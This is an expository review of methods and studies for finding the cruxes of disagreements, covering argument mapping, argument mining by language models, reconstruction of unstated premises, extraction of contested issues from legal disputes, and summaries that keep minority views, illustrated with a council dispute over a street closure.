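For comparison, a meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations from critical-thinking teaching of all kinds, according to Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German service that summarises education research. The review chapter *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking* finds the largest improvements mainly in courses built on computer-assisted mapping. But the size of the gain depends on the test. Cullen and colleagues cite earlier work in which students took both the LSAT section and a popular critical-thinking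 test, and gained only about a third as much on the LSAT section.

Many of the studies are also weak. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, of which 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. In *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, Crudele and Raffaghelli tested a single group three times over four days. The students' scores rose, but there was no comparison group, so they might simply have got used to the tests.

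These courses aimed at reasoning in general, but finding a crux also requires reading an opponent fairly. Cullen and Sharma's *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study* describes a pilot in which people saw an argument for a wall on the US border with Mexico as prose, as a map, or as a jumbled map with the same claims in places that made no logical sense. Among people who read the prose, opponents of the wall thought the argument less intelligent than supporters did. Among those who saw the logical map, that difference disappeared, and opponents rated the argument 0.63 standard deviations higher than opponents who read the prose. The jumbled map did no better than prose, so people weren't just impressed by a diagram. The pilot used only one argument, but it suggests that a map could help Doyle take Marsh's case seriously.

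### How far mappers agree

Two people can read the same short text and draw different maps. In *Ranking the annotators*, Peldszus and Stede (2013) had 26 students map 23 German texts of five segments each, after about half an hour with written guidelines. For each segment, the students recorded which side it was on, whether and how it supported or attacked something, what its target was, and whether it did so alone. Two students gave the same full description 44% of the time, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.38. Among the six students best at spotting the central claim, it was 0.69. Peldszus (2017) later found, in the thesis *Automatic recognition of argumentation structure in short monological texts*, that experts map very consistently, while results from non-experts depend heavily on their training and commitment.

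The students had trouble with distinctions that matter for cruxes. Their kappa for whether a segment worked alone or with another was 0.46. If a mapper drew Doyle's two premises about drivers as independent reasons, neither would look essential, and the map would not show the crux. Cullen and colleagues list this mistake among their own students' common errors.

Undercuts were harder still. When one student marked an opponent's objection as an undercut, another student agreed only 15% of the time and called it a direct attack on a statement 47% of the time. This confusion may matter less. For example, one mapper might treat the tram stop as an undercut and another as a direct reason to expect steady takings, but on either map Marsh can concede the point about drivers and keep his forecast.

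### Maps drawn by language models

Pirozelli and colleagues' system uses a series of prompts to build a map. The model first lists the statements in a text and picks out the main conclusion. It then finds the statements that support or attack that conclusion, and does the same for each of those statements. Further prompts separate linked premises from independent ones, add implicit premises and look for undercuts.

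The researchers ran the system with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. On 42 short arguments from a textbook whose author had drawn reference maps, the system found the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time. It also got 81% of the links between statements right, counting only arguments in which at least two of its statements matched the author's. Two raters, who could accept readings that differed from the author's, gave its sorting of linked and independent premises an average of 2.85 out of 3. But the maps varied considerably from run to run, so the candidate cruxes taken from them could vary too.

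Longer texts were much harder. On student essays, the system scored 0.4 out of 100 for finding the links, against 55.7 for an earlier system trained for such tasks. The low score was due largely to strict scoring, which gave no credit for a statement unless its boundaries matched the reference exactly. Even when the researchers supplied the correct statements, the score rose only to 22.9. On shorter medical abstracts, it reached 51.5 with the same help.

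A model can also map its own reasoning. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 draw 180 maps of arguments for answers to logic and pattern puzzles. After the researchers had refined the prompts, only five maps had structural faults, and each of those had too many connecting lines. A well-formed map can still contain a bad argument. The researchers had the model argue for a wrong answer in 60 of the maps, and in half of those it drew a false conclusion from sound evidence.

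They then tested whether readers could catch such errors. In the study, 204 people each answered a puzzle, saw the model's reasoning as text or as a map with the same content, and answered again. On hard verbal puzzles, people who saw maps were 20 percentage points less likely to follow the model into a wrong answer. On visual puzzles, maps made people 23 points less likely to correct the model's errors. Participants were less satisfied with maps on the verbal puzzles, where maps helped, and more satisfied with them on the visual ones. A council dispute is closer to the verbal puzzles, but it rarely has a known correct answer.

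In GroundWork, a model can suggest a missing warrant or a rebuttal, but the suggestion is added to the user's working map only if a person accepts it. Vink and colleagues evaluated the software with three worked scenarios and sessions with four experts. This evaluation can show how people might correct a map together with a model, but it doesn't establish how often the model's suggestions are right.

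### What a map leaves out

A map shows what supports what, but not how much weight a person gives each reason. The experts who tried GroundWork likewise separated the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from its standing, which depended on things like its source's authority and how recent the evidence was.

Counting the boxes on each side doesn't solve the problem. In another of Vink and colleagues' scenarios, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the software finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against. Twelve of the sixteen come from studies whose positive results were in mice, so they depend on the unstated warrant that what works in mice will work in people. One of the four against is a large clinical trial's conclusion that adding the drug brought patients no extra benefit.

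Cullen and colleagues' software lets a mapper draw thicker lines for stronger reasons. But the mapper has to learn how strong each reason is from the person making the argument, and meeting minutes seldom record that.

Doyle has two independent reasons on his map, one about drivers and one about vans. If he learned that drivers spend very little, he would give up his forecast, because he expects the stock shortages to cost the shops only 1% or 2% of their takings. The map suggests that he would keep it, because the reason about vans would remain. Another councillor might accept every statement that Doyle accepts but expect the shortages to cost 10%. Their maps would be identical, but the drivers' share would be a crux only for Doyle.

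## Extracting arguments and points in dispute from text

Before mapping Doyle's argument, someone has to find it in the minutes. Argument mining automates this work. A program picks premises and conclusions out of ordinary text and records which ones support or attack which others. Any system that looks for cruxes in a transcript has to do something similar, and it will miss a crux if it doesn't extract the premise behind it.

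### From a speech to linked statements

Suppose the minutes quote Doyle:

> Thank you, chair. I walked down the street on Saturday. The closure will cut the shops' takings, because most of the money comes from drivers. Some say a new tram stop will replace them. But the tram doesn't run after six.

The program first separates the argument from everything else, which here means dropping the first two sentences. It then cuts the rest into units that each make one statement. The third sentence contains two, so there are four units:

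1. The closure will cut the shops' takings.
2. Most of the money comes from drivers.
3. A new tram stop will replace them.
4. The tram doesn't run after six.

Next, the program labels the units. Unit 1 is the conclusion, which papers on argument mining usually call a claim, and the others are premises. Last, it links them. Unit 2 supports unit 1, unit 3 attacks unit 1, and unit 4 attacks unit 3. A thorough system would also record that unit 3 isn't Doyle's own view, and would replace "them" with "the drivers" so that the unit makes sense by itself.

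The words "because" and "but" make this passage easy. If Doyle had said only "Most of the money comes from drivers. The closure will cut the shops' takings," the program would have to work out from the meaning which sentence gave the reason for the other.

Early programs usually handled one step at a time. For example, a 2007 program picked out argumentative sentences in newspapers, parliamentary records and online discussions with about 74% accuracy, according to *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*. To train and test a program on the whole sequence, researchers needed texts in which people had marked the units and links. Stab and Gurevych produced a collection that became the standard, made up of 402 essays from a website where students ask for feedback on their writing. Three annotators, following 31 pages of guidelines, independently marked 80 of the essays, and one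 of them marked the rest.

### Scoring the result

Suppose a program returns five units from Doyle's speech. It gets units 1, 2 and 3 exactly right, wrongly includes "I walked down the street on Saturday", and cuts unit 4 short at "The tram doesn't run".

Precision is the share of the returned units that are correct, here three out of five, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the correct units that the program returned, here three out of four, or 0.75. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.67. It is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a program can't get a good score by returning every sentence. When there are several labels, macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label such as "attack" counts as much as a common one.

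All these scores depend on what counts as a match. If the scorer accepts "The tram doesn't run" as close enough, precision rises to 0.80, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.89.

The correct answers come from people, who don't always agree either. Suppose two annotators look for attack links among four units, which make twelve ordered pairs. One marks two attacks, and the other marks only one of these, the attack of unit 4 on unit 3. They agree on eleven pairs, or 92%, but mainly because both left most pairs blank. If they had placed the same numbers of marks at random, they would have agreed on 78% of pairs on average. Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.917 − 0.778) / (1 − 0.778), or 0.625.

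Correcting for chance agreement makes a big difference for the student essays. The annotators agreed on 99.6% of pairs about whether there was an attack, but they marked attacks in only 0.9% of pairs, so someone who never marked any would have agreed with the others about 99% of the time. Kappa was 0.737 for attacks, 0.708 for support, and only 0.635 for which sentences contained a claim. When one annotator saw a claim, another called the sentence a premise 31% of the time. Claims and premises are easy to confuse because a statement in the middle of a chain of reasoning is both a conclusion from what comes before it and a premise for what comes after.

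### How well models find units and links

In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to copy a text and insert tags around each claim and premise. The best model, Llama-3-8B, reached a macro-F1 of 0.893 on the student essays. Agreement between human annotators was 0.886 on the same scale.

That doesn't mean the model reads arguments better than people do, because it learned to imitate one fixed set of annotations, while the human figure compares people who worked independently. The scoring also ignored the text that followed a copying error. When Elguendouze and colleagues realigned the copies with the originals to include that text, the score fell to 0.845. On informal web comments, the model scored only 0.562 even with the more generous scoring.

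Without training, the same three models generally scored below 0.23, partly because they often failed to copy the text. They are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the researchers chose them to test the training method rather than the latest systems. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks involving arguments, without training them first. The best, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.597 on the sixteen argument-mining tasks when the prompt included a few examples. But it scored 0.212 on cutting informal web comments into units, where only an exact match counted. The best model trained for that task scored 0.270.

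Links between statements are harder to identify, because the program has to judge two statements together. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models the correct units from 80 student essays and asked whether one unit in each pair supported the other, attacked it or did neither. When the first model's answer was uncertain, two copies of it generated arguments for the two most likely answers, and a stronger model chose between them. This method's macro-F1 was 0.585, barely above the stronger model's 0.578 when it answered alone. Using this debate step for every pair lowered the score to 0.561.

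The F1 was 0.630 for support links and 0.427 for attack links. Annotators agreed about attacks at least as well as about support, so their disagreements don't explain the difference. Rarity explains part of it, since only 42 of the 2,407 pairs were attacks and a few dozen false positives are enough to make precision poor. Still, attack links are the most important ones for finding cruxes, because they mark where two lines of reasoning conflict.

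Models do better when they only have to say which side an argument is on. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 correctly sorted 91.9% of arguments from debate websites into those for and against a given thesis. Its accuracy was 78.0% on a collection that also included sentences with no argument in them. The annotators of that collection agreed with a kappa of 0.723, so people may also disagree about some of the cases the model got wrong. But Pietroń and colleagues also found that the models shared some mistakes, such as missing implied criticism. If Marsh said "I'm sure the butcher has counted every customer," a model might record him as trusting the butcher's figures.

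### How one mistake leads to others

If a program misses unit 3 of Doyle's speech, it also loses two of the three links, because both involve the tram stop. Unit 4 then has nothing to attack, so the program might drop it or attach it to unit 1 as another reason why takings will fall. If it does the latter, Doyle would seem to be arguing that the shops will lose money because the tram stops at six, and a crux-finder might suggest the tram timetable as his crux. This could happen even if every later step worked perfectly on its input.

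Pirozelli and colleagues' system found far more of the links in student essays when it was given the correct units, which shows how much finding links depends on the earlier steps. But its near-zero link score from raw text understates how well it identified the units. Its F1 for finding them was around 0.82 when the researchers counted units as matching if they overlapped by about 60%, and it dropped sharply only when they required an overlap of more than 90%.

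Many of these small differences in wording, such as whether a unit starts with "but", don't matter for finding a crux. But if Doyle says "Takings will fall if the tram is late" and the program keeps only "Takings will fall", the meaning has changed even though most of the words match. Strict scoring treats both errors as equally bad, and loose scoring may count both as correct, so neither score shows how often a system would give the councillors the wrong premise to discuss.

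### Filling in what the speaker left out

Even perfect extraction would leave a gap in Doyle's argument, because he never says why the money drivers spend would be lost. Argument theorists call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Speakers leave out what their listeners already accept, but they may also leave out what would look doubtful if stated. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, describe a study of slogans from Italy's 2006 election campaign. Voters rarely challenged claims the slogans only implied, such as that the Left would open the borders, but objected at once to versions that stated them outright. A system that skips unstated premises may therefore miss the ones most worth disputing.

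The trouble is that more than one premise can fill the same gap. Here are four that might connect the drivers' spending to a fall in takings:

- Drivers who can't park will shop elsewhere.
- No driver will ever come to the street by any other means.
- Drivers who can't park within ten minutes' walk will shop elsewhere.
- If most of the money comes from drivers, the closure will cut the shops' takings.

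We can't use logic to choose between them. The last one makes the argument valid but adds nothing. Anyone can make any argument valid by adding that if its premises are true, so is its conclusion. The second is much stronger than Doyle needs. If a system attributes that premise to him, Marsh can refute it by finding one driver who would take the bus, and Doyle will rightly complain of a straw man.

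A charitable reading can also go wrong, by improving someone's argument and inventing a crux that they reject. Suppose a system picks the third premise because it is the most reasonable. There is a car park eight minutes away, so the system reports that the whole dispute depends on whether that car park has enough spaces. Marsh counts them and finds that it does. This doesn't change Doyle's mind, because he never believed that customers carrying half a lamb would walk eight minutes.

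Several experiments show that the text gives little guidance about what an argument leaves unstated. Pastor and Oostdijk collected 1,482 tweets about Covid and immigration, and at least three people independently checked each one for a missing premise or conclusion. Annotators had to name the pattern of reasoning, such as an accusation of inconsistency, and write out everything needed for the conclusion to follow. Even on the simple question of whether anything was missing, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.516, on the same scale as kappa.

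In one of the tweets, the writer tells an official that they should go to jail for imposing a "useless" vaccine and taking away people's rights. Pastor and Oostdijk supply the unstated premise that imposing the vaccine was morally wrong. Another reader might think the doubtful premise is that officials who do wrong belong in jail. Someone who opposed the mandate could accept the first premise and reject the second, so it matters which one a system writes down.

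When people write the missing premise in their own words, the results vary even more. In a 2016 study by Boltužić and Šnajder, which Pastor and Oostdijk include in their review, the premises that different annotators wrote for the same gap shared only 32% of their words. Some premises may have meant the same thing in different words, so this figure probably exaggerates the disagreement.

Language models readily fill in an argument's missing premises. The system in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) prompts DeepSeek v3.2 to connect a premise to a claim in one, two or three intermediate steps, and the model can produce all three versions. When prompted, it can also write premises that fail to support the claim or that contradict it. A plausible premise from a model is therefore weak evidence that the speaker had it in mind.

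How well models seem to do depends on the task. One test in *ArgBench* gives the model a claim and two possible missing premises, and the model picks the one that fits. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.908, but the right premise had already been written, and writing it is the hard part when all you have is the minutes of a meeting. When the model has to write the missing premise itself, *ArgBench* measures how closely its words resemble a reference answer. On all the writing tasks combined, scores ranged only from 0.789 for a small DeepSeek model to 0.865 for GPT-4.1, which makes it hard to tell a good reconstruction from a bad one.

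Human raters judged Pirozelli and colleagues' system more favourably. On arguments from a textbook, two raters scored the implicit premises it added at 2.86 out of 3 on average and gave the same score 95% of the time. Yet in an argument about which way some thieves had fled, the system added five premises, most of them variations on the idea that a well-trained guard would have been awake and seen the thieves. In an argument about the causes of the universe, it added the same sentence twice. The raters judged whether the premises were adequate, missing or redundant, but couldn't check whether the person making the argument would have endorsed them.

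A system could at least show its uncertainty by offering Doyle several premises and asking which he holds. Pastor and Oostdijk's preliminary experiments on the tweets give some support for keeping more than one reading. Models that learned from all the annotators' answers could detect enthymemes better than models that learned only the majority view, and the improvement was largest on the tweets that had divided the annotators most.

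### Asking directly for the point in dispute

A system could skip all these steps and ask a model what two people disagree about. The LSAT, the law school entrance test, asks candidates this in its "point at issue" questions. Each question gives short statements by two speakers and asks which of five options they disagree about. The correct option is one on which both speakers have taken conflicting positions, openly or by clear implication.

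For example:

> Marsh: Most customers come on foot or by bus, so the closure won't hurt the shops. It will also make the air cleaner.
>
> Doyle: The closure will hurt the shops. Drivers spend far more than people on foot, and they'll go elsewhere if they can't park.

"The closure will make the air cleaner" is a wrong answer because Doyle hasn't said anything about the air. "Shops need customers" is wrong because both sides agree on it. "The closure will hurt the shops" is right, but it is useless as a crux because it is the conclusion they were already arguing about.

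The rule about positions can also exclude the real crux. When these two questioned each other properly, they found that their double crux was the share of takings that comes from drivers. In this exchange, Marsh talks about how many customers drive but never mentions how much they spend, so a model that applied the LSAT's rule correctly would have to reject spending as a point at issue. The rule suits an exam, where candidates may use only what is on the page, but a mediator would want to ask Marsh about spending. Each LSAT contains only a few of these questions, so a model's overall score is weak evidence of how well it answers them.

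Courts and arbitrators also need lists of contested issues, and their records give researchers real disputes to work with. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) used language models to summarise 104 motor-insurance disputes from India and 351 disputes over internet domain names. Three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini) each summarised a dispute under fixed headings, including the facts both parties accept and the points they dispute. GPT-4o-mini then merged the three summaries.

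In one case, a truck owner took out insurance on 19 December 2002 and reported the truck stolen from Bodhgaya on 23 December. The insurer said that thieves had stolen it elsewhere on 18 December, the day before the policy began, and that the owner had shown its inspector a different vehicle. The merged summary sensibly lists three points of disagreement: the date of the theft, its place, and whether it happened before the insurance started. But it also lists the insurer's account of where and when the theft happened among the facts both parties accept.

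Mistakes like this can affect the system's later advice. In another case, the summary attributed to the insurer the argument that the driver had a valid licence, which helped the driver. A model then rated this argument weak and counted that against the insurer. Across the insurance disputes, the best version of the system picked the winner 80% of the time, compared with 66% for always picking the customer.

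Pawar and colleagues had no expert-written lists of contested points to compare with their own, so they used sentences that another program had labelled as facts or issues. Their measures included ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to judge how close the words are in meaning. For the facts and points of disagreement in the insurance cases, the ROUGE-L score was 0.22 and the BERTScore was 0.63. These low scores don't necessarily mean the lists were poor, because even a good short summary would share few words with long passages from a judgment.

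Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, report much higher scores. They took 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court and had language models play the parties and the mediator. After hearing the parties' opening statements and reading the facts, the mediator listed the points of contention. DeepSeek-V3's lists scored 0.8247 on BERTScore and 0.5404 on ROUGE-L. Of the seven models tested, GLM-4-Plus did best, with 0.8354 and 0.5581, and Llama-3.1-70B did worst, with 0.7647 and 0.3847. GPT-4o extracted the reference lists from the case records, and people then checked them, so models that phrase things like GPT-4o may have an advantage.

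These scores measure only how similar the wording is, so they don't mean that DeepSeek-V3 found 82% of the contested points. They can be too high or too low. "Whether the truck was stolen before 19 December" and "Whether the truck was inspected before 19 December" are different issues, but they score 0.88 on ROUGE-L because only one word in eight differs. "Did the theft predate the cover?" raises the same issue as the first example but scores 0.14 against it.

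Another part of the same study shows that good answers can differ a lot in wording. Chen and colleagues asked three legal experts to write what a mediator or party would say next at 50 points in simulated mediations. Even the two most similar of the three experts' answers had an average BERTScore of only 0.69. In a better test of contention-finding, lawyers would match each point on a model's list to a point on an expert's list, and the results would be reported as precision and recall.

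### Why a point in dispute may not be a crux

Even a perfect list of contested points would not show which one is the crux. The truck owner and the insurer disagree about all three points on their list, but the crux is the date of the theft. If the theft happened on 18 December, the insurer owes nothing. If it happened on 23 December, while the policy was in force, the insurer's reason for refusing to pay is gone. In both cases, where the truck was matters only as evidence about the date. The third point, whether the theft came before the insurance, is the same question as the date, because nobody disputes when the policy started.

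Here the rules of insurance make it fairly clear which disagreement matters, but this is less clear from Doyle's speech. Marsh might dispute unit 4, about the tram timetable, by pointing to a plan for evening trams, and an argument-mining system could extract that disagreement correctly. But Doyle may expect takings to fall even if the trams run until midnight, and the minutes don't record whether he does.

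## Summarising a dispute without hiding the disagreement

An argument-mining program can turn a long meeting into hundreds of statements and links. Most people will read a summary instead. If the summary leaves out the disagreement, neither a person nor a model can use it to find the crux.

A useful summary of a dispute keeps each side's position, the reasons for it, who holds them, and where they conflict. For Marsh and Doyle, two sentences are enough:

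> Marsh expects the shops' takings to fall by 5% at most, because an old bus survey found that few customers drive. Doyle expects a larger fall, because the butcher told him that drivers spend the most, and he thinks they'll go elsewhere if they can't park.

A summary can hide the disagreement even if every sentence in it sounds reasonable. "The councillors expect takings to fall somewhat" averages the two forecasts into one that neither man holds. "Speakers were mainly worried about deliveries" reflects what most speakers said but omits the question of how customers travel, which came up only once. "Both sides cited surveys" makes their evidence look equivalent, though Doyle has only the butcher's word.

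Another common format lists the points for the closure, such as quiet and cleaner air, next to the points against it, such as parking and deliveries. Both lists may be accurate, but the reader can't tell which point on one list contradicts a point on the other. Marsh could accept everything on Doyle's list and still want the closure.

### Grouping arguments under key points

Key point analysis summarises hundreds of comments at once. In *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization*, Van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues (2024) divide it into two steps. A program first writes or selects key points, which are short statements that each capture the gist of many arguments. It then matches each argument to the key points it expresses, which makes it possible to count the arguments for each point. If 200 residents wrote to the council, the result might be "Deliveries will be harder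 (64 comments)", "The air will be cleaner (51)" and "Drivers will shop elsewhere (23)".

Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025), in *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, added four language models to systems of this kind. They scored each list of key points on coverage, the share of the reference key points it includes, and on redundancy, the share of the list that repeats other points. Coverage counted for two-thirds of the total, and one minus redundancy for the remaining third. For example, suppose a list of ten key points covers nine of ten reference points but makes only eight distinct points. Its coverage is 0.9, its redundancy is 0.2, and its total is (2 × 0.9 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.87.

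The best system used Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the four models. It scored 0.925 on ArgKP21, a standard collection of short arguments written by crowd workers, and 0.900 on posts from a debate forum. The same system scored 0.848 and 0.770 without a language model, and 0.812 and 0.784 with Llama-3.3-70B, which tended to write repetitive fragments such as "Offers freedom" and "Has many freedoms".

These totals slightly overstate typical performance because Altemeyer and colleagues reported each system's best settings. GPT-4o-mini produced the scores, and the researchers compared them with four people's judgments of 126 generated summaries. Across all topics, the model's coverage scores correlated with the human ones at up to 0.767, compared with 0.265 for the best of six older measures of textual similarity.

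Real arguments are longer than those in ArgKP21 and often refer back to what the other person said. *ARGCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) is a harder test built from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. It contains 12,262 arguments on 3,131 topics. The arguments are about ten times as long as those in ArgKP21 and have an average of 2.8 key points each, compared with 0.76.

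A method designed for short arguments like those in ArgKP21 scored 61.7 out of 100 on that collection but 48.7 on the new one, even though the researchers trained its model, Flan-T5-large, on the new arguments. Gemma-2-9B, a small general-purpose model, scored 60.8 without training for the task. The score measures how closely each key point resembles its best match in a reference list, which here was written by GPT-4o-mini. Two of the researchers checked about 130 arguments and found that the list missed at least one key point in about 16% of them, though they often disagreed about which ones (kappa 0.33).

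The original poster can mark replies that change their mind. Those marks are a clue to people's cruxes, but the benchmark doesn't use them. It treats everything the original poster writes as an argument for their side, so it would count even a concession as support for the view they had just given up.

In both studies, the systems summarise one side at a time. Even a perfect score would therefore mean two complete lists that never meet.

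### Points that few people make

A method that groups and counts arguments may miss a point that only one person makes. Altemeyer and colleagues tested some systems that set aside any group of arguments below a minimum size, or move its members into the nearest larger group. In the council meeting, that could remove the question of how customers travel.

Van der Meer and colleagues tested how well three methods handled rare points: a 2023 version of ChatGPT, IBM's Project Debater, and SMatchToPR, a smaller system trained to match arguments to key points. They used ArgKP21, arguments from debate websites, and comments from a public consultation on Covid policy. ChatGPT wrote good key points but matched arguments to them poorly, and its matching got worse on all three collections when the researchers kept only the key points with the fewest arguments. The other two methods also tended to do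 worse on rare points, although SMatchToPR's results hardly changed on the arguments from debate websites.

In the Covid consultation, the rarer key points added content of their own. Of the noun phrases in arguments for these points, 64% never appeared in arguments for the more common ones. In ArgKP21 the figure was only 17%, because its creators had removed key points with few arguments. A high score on ArgKP21 is therefore weak evidence that a method keeps minority opinions.

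### Merging opinions before writing

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) suspected that models lose disagreements because they have to work out what a group thinks while writing about it. Their system, described in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separates the two tasks. They tested it on Rotten Tomatoes reviews of 914 films, averaging 94 short reviews per film.

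First, Qwen2.5-72B records whether each review is positive or negative about each of seven aspects of the film, including the plot, the script and the pacing. A formula then selects, from all possible sets of seven verdicts, the one with the least total disagreement with the reviews. Finally, a language model turns each verdict into a sentence and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

The researchers compared this with giving a model all the reviews and asking for a summary, and with having it answer questions about the reviews first. GPT-4.1 rated the summaries out of 10 on several criteria. One was contrast, meaning how clearly a summary showed that reviewers disagreed:

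| Model writing the summary | Directly from reviews | After answering questions | From merged verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | – | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |

Merging helped the two Llama models greatly, made little difference to the Qwen models, and made GPT-5 worse. Part of the Llama models' improvement was unrelated to disagreement. For the one film whose summaries the paper prints in full, both Llama models responded to the raw reviews with code or instructions for writing a summary instead of a summary.

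Aghaebe and colleagues' merging formula gives much the same result as majority voting, although they present it as an alternative. For each aspect separately, it adds up the disagreements each verdict would create and picks the verdict with the fewest. Suppose 60 critics like a film's plot and 34 dislike it. Calling the plot good creates 34 disagreements and calling it bad creates 60, so the merged verdict is "good" and leaves out the view of the 34 critics. Only a tie produces an intermediate verdict, and the prompt that turns verdicts into sentences mentions only favourable and unfavourable ones.

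Surprisingly, four of the five models scored above 6 for showing disagreement when they wrote from merged verdicts. GPT-4.1 may have given their summaries credit for contrasts between aspects. For the film *The Words*, the summaries made from merged verdicts praise the acting and criticise the plot, but none mentions that critics disagreed about either. When GPT-5 read the reviews directly, it wrote that critics faulted the film's execution while the performances got "some praise". The researchers also read summaries of 50 films themselves and found that GPT-5's direct summaries separated majority from minority views most systematically.

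To find a crux, it seems better to let a strong model read the original text. If seven of ten councillors thought that most customers walk, merging their views would record that most customers walk, and the premise would no longer look disputed.

The study also shows that the usual similarity scores are a poor measure of contrast. Llama-3.2-3B's direct summaries got a BERTScore of 0.83 and GPT-5's got 0.84, although their contrast scores were 1.18 and 6.66.

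### Scoring support and attack

Members of the European Parliament debate the numbered paragraphs of a proposal, so researchers can check whether a summary accurately reflects the support for each one. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) turn a debate into a network in which each argument supports or attacks a paragraph or another argument. They then compare the network built from the transcript with the one built from the summary.

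Each paragraph starts with a strength of 0.5, and each argument with 0.2. Two supporting arguments with strengths *a* and *b* combine to *a* + *b* − *ab*, so two arguments of 0.2 make 0.36. Attacks combine in the same way. The difference between the two totals moves the paragraph's strength towards 1 if support is greater, or towards 0 if attack is greater. With one supporter and two attackers, the attacks outweigh the support by 0.16, so the paragraph's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.42.

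The researchers asked Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku for comprehensive summaries of debates from 2006 to 2008, and reported scores for two debates:

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Average share of arguments in favour | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Paragraphs still on the same side of 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
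| Paragraphs within 0.1 of their original strength | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

In the transcripts, the share of arguments in favour averaged 0.53 and 0.50. Two other measures were of little use. Nearly all the arguments in the summaries were relevant to some paragraph. Every summary also got a perfect score on a stricter test of whether each paragraph was acceptable, but only because no paragraph passed the test in any of the networks.

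One paragraph of the second debate was a call for the EU to continue a programme for improving regulation. The paragraph's strength was 0.47 in the transcript, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary kept six arguments against it, while Haiku's kept only one, that the report might worsen inequality by supporting large companies.

The other low scores are harder to interpret. Sonnet's change from 0.47 to 0.54 is small but counts as switching sides. Shortening a debate also changes the strengths by itself. Suppose 40 arguments directly support a paragraph and 10 directly attack it. Total support and total attack are then both close to their maximum of 1, and the paragraph's strength is 0.55. A summary with four supporting arguments and one attacking argument keeps the same proportions, but the strength rises to 0.70, which fails the test of staying within 0.1.

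The networks contain mistakes too. Claude Haiku 4.5 built them, and in a separate test on 481 pairs of arguments it chose the same relation as human experts 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the experts 74% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other on 76.6% of pairs. For example, in the network for Sonnet's summary, a remark that the report responded to growing problems in the EU's internal market is marked as support for the regulation programme. The study gives good reason to worry that summaries drop opposition, but its scores don't measure precisely how much.

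### Claims that split a group

A summary can also look for disagreement on purpose. The AI Objectives Institute (2024) developed Talk to the City, whose summaries normally put the most common claims first. The prototype in *Finding cruxes in T3C* looks instead for the claims that divide speakers most evenly. Suppose six residents discuss the street closure:

| Speaker | Will takings fall by more than 5%? | "The council handled this badly" | Would changing their mind about the council change their forecast? | "Drivers bring in most of the money" | Would changing their mind about drivers change their forecast? |
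|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Agrees | No | Agrees | Yes |
| Bose | Yes | Agrees | No | Agrees | Yes |
| Cole | Yes | Agrees | No | Agrees | Yes |
| Dunn | No | Disagrees | No | Agrees | No |
| Eady | No | Disagrees | No | Agrees | No |
| Frost | No | Disagrees | No | Disagrees | Yes |

The claim about the council splits the group three to three and predicts everyone's forecast, but nobody's forecast depends on it. The claim about drivers splits the group five to one, yet it is a crux for four of the six. (Dunn and Eady expect the drivers to switch to the new tram.) A tool that looks for an even split would choose the claim about the council.

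The prototype then compares claims in pairs. Each speaker adds 0 to a pair's score if they agree with both claims or disagree with both, 1 if they agree with only one, and 0.5 if their view on either is unknown. The developers call the results a controversy matrix, but a pair can score high even when the speakers all agree with each other. If all six residents agreed that shops need customers and rejected a ban on pedestrians, that pair would get the maximum score of 6.

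The score also depends on wording. The pair "Takings will fall by more than 5%" and "Drivers bring in most of the money" scores 2, because only Dunn and Eady accept one claim and reject the other. If the model had written the second claim as "Most of the money comes from people who don't drive", the pair would score 4, although nobody's opinion had changed.

The developers tried the prototype on up to ten essays about AI and found a mistake in one of its first results. The model had recorded that the AI researcher Katja Grace disagreed with a claim because it attributed to her an opinion that her essay only listed as other people's. Readers of a summary with this kind of error would look for a crux between people who might agree.

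### Statements a group can endorse

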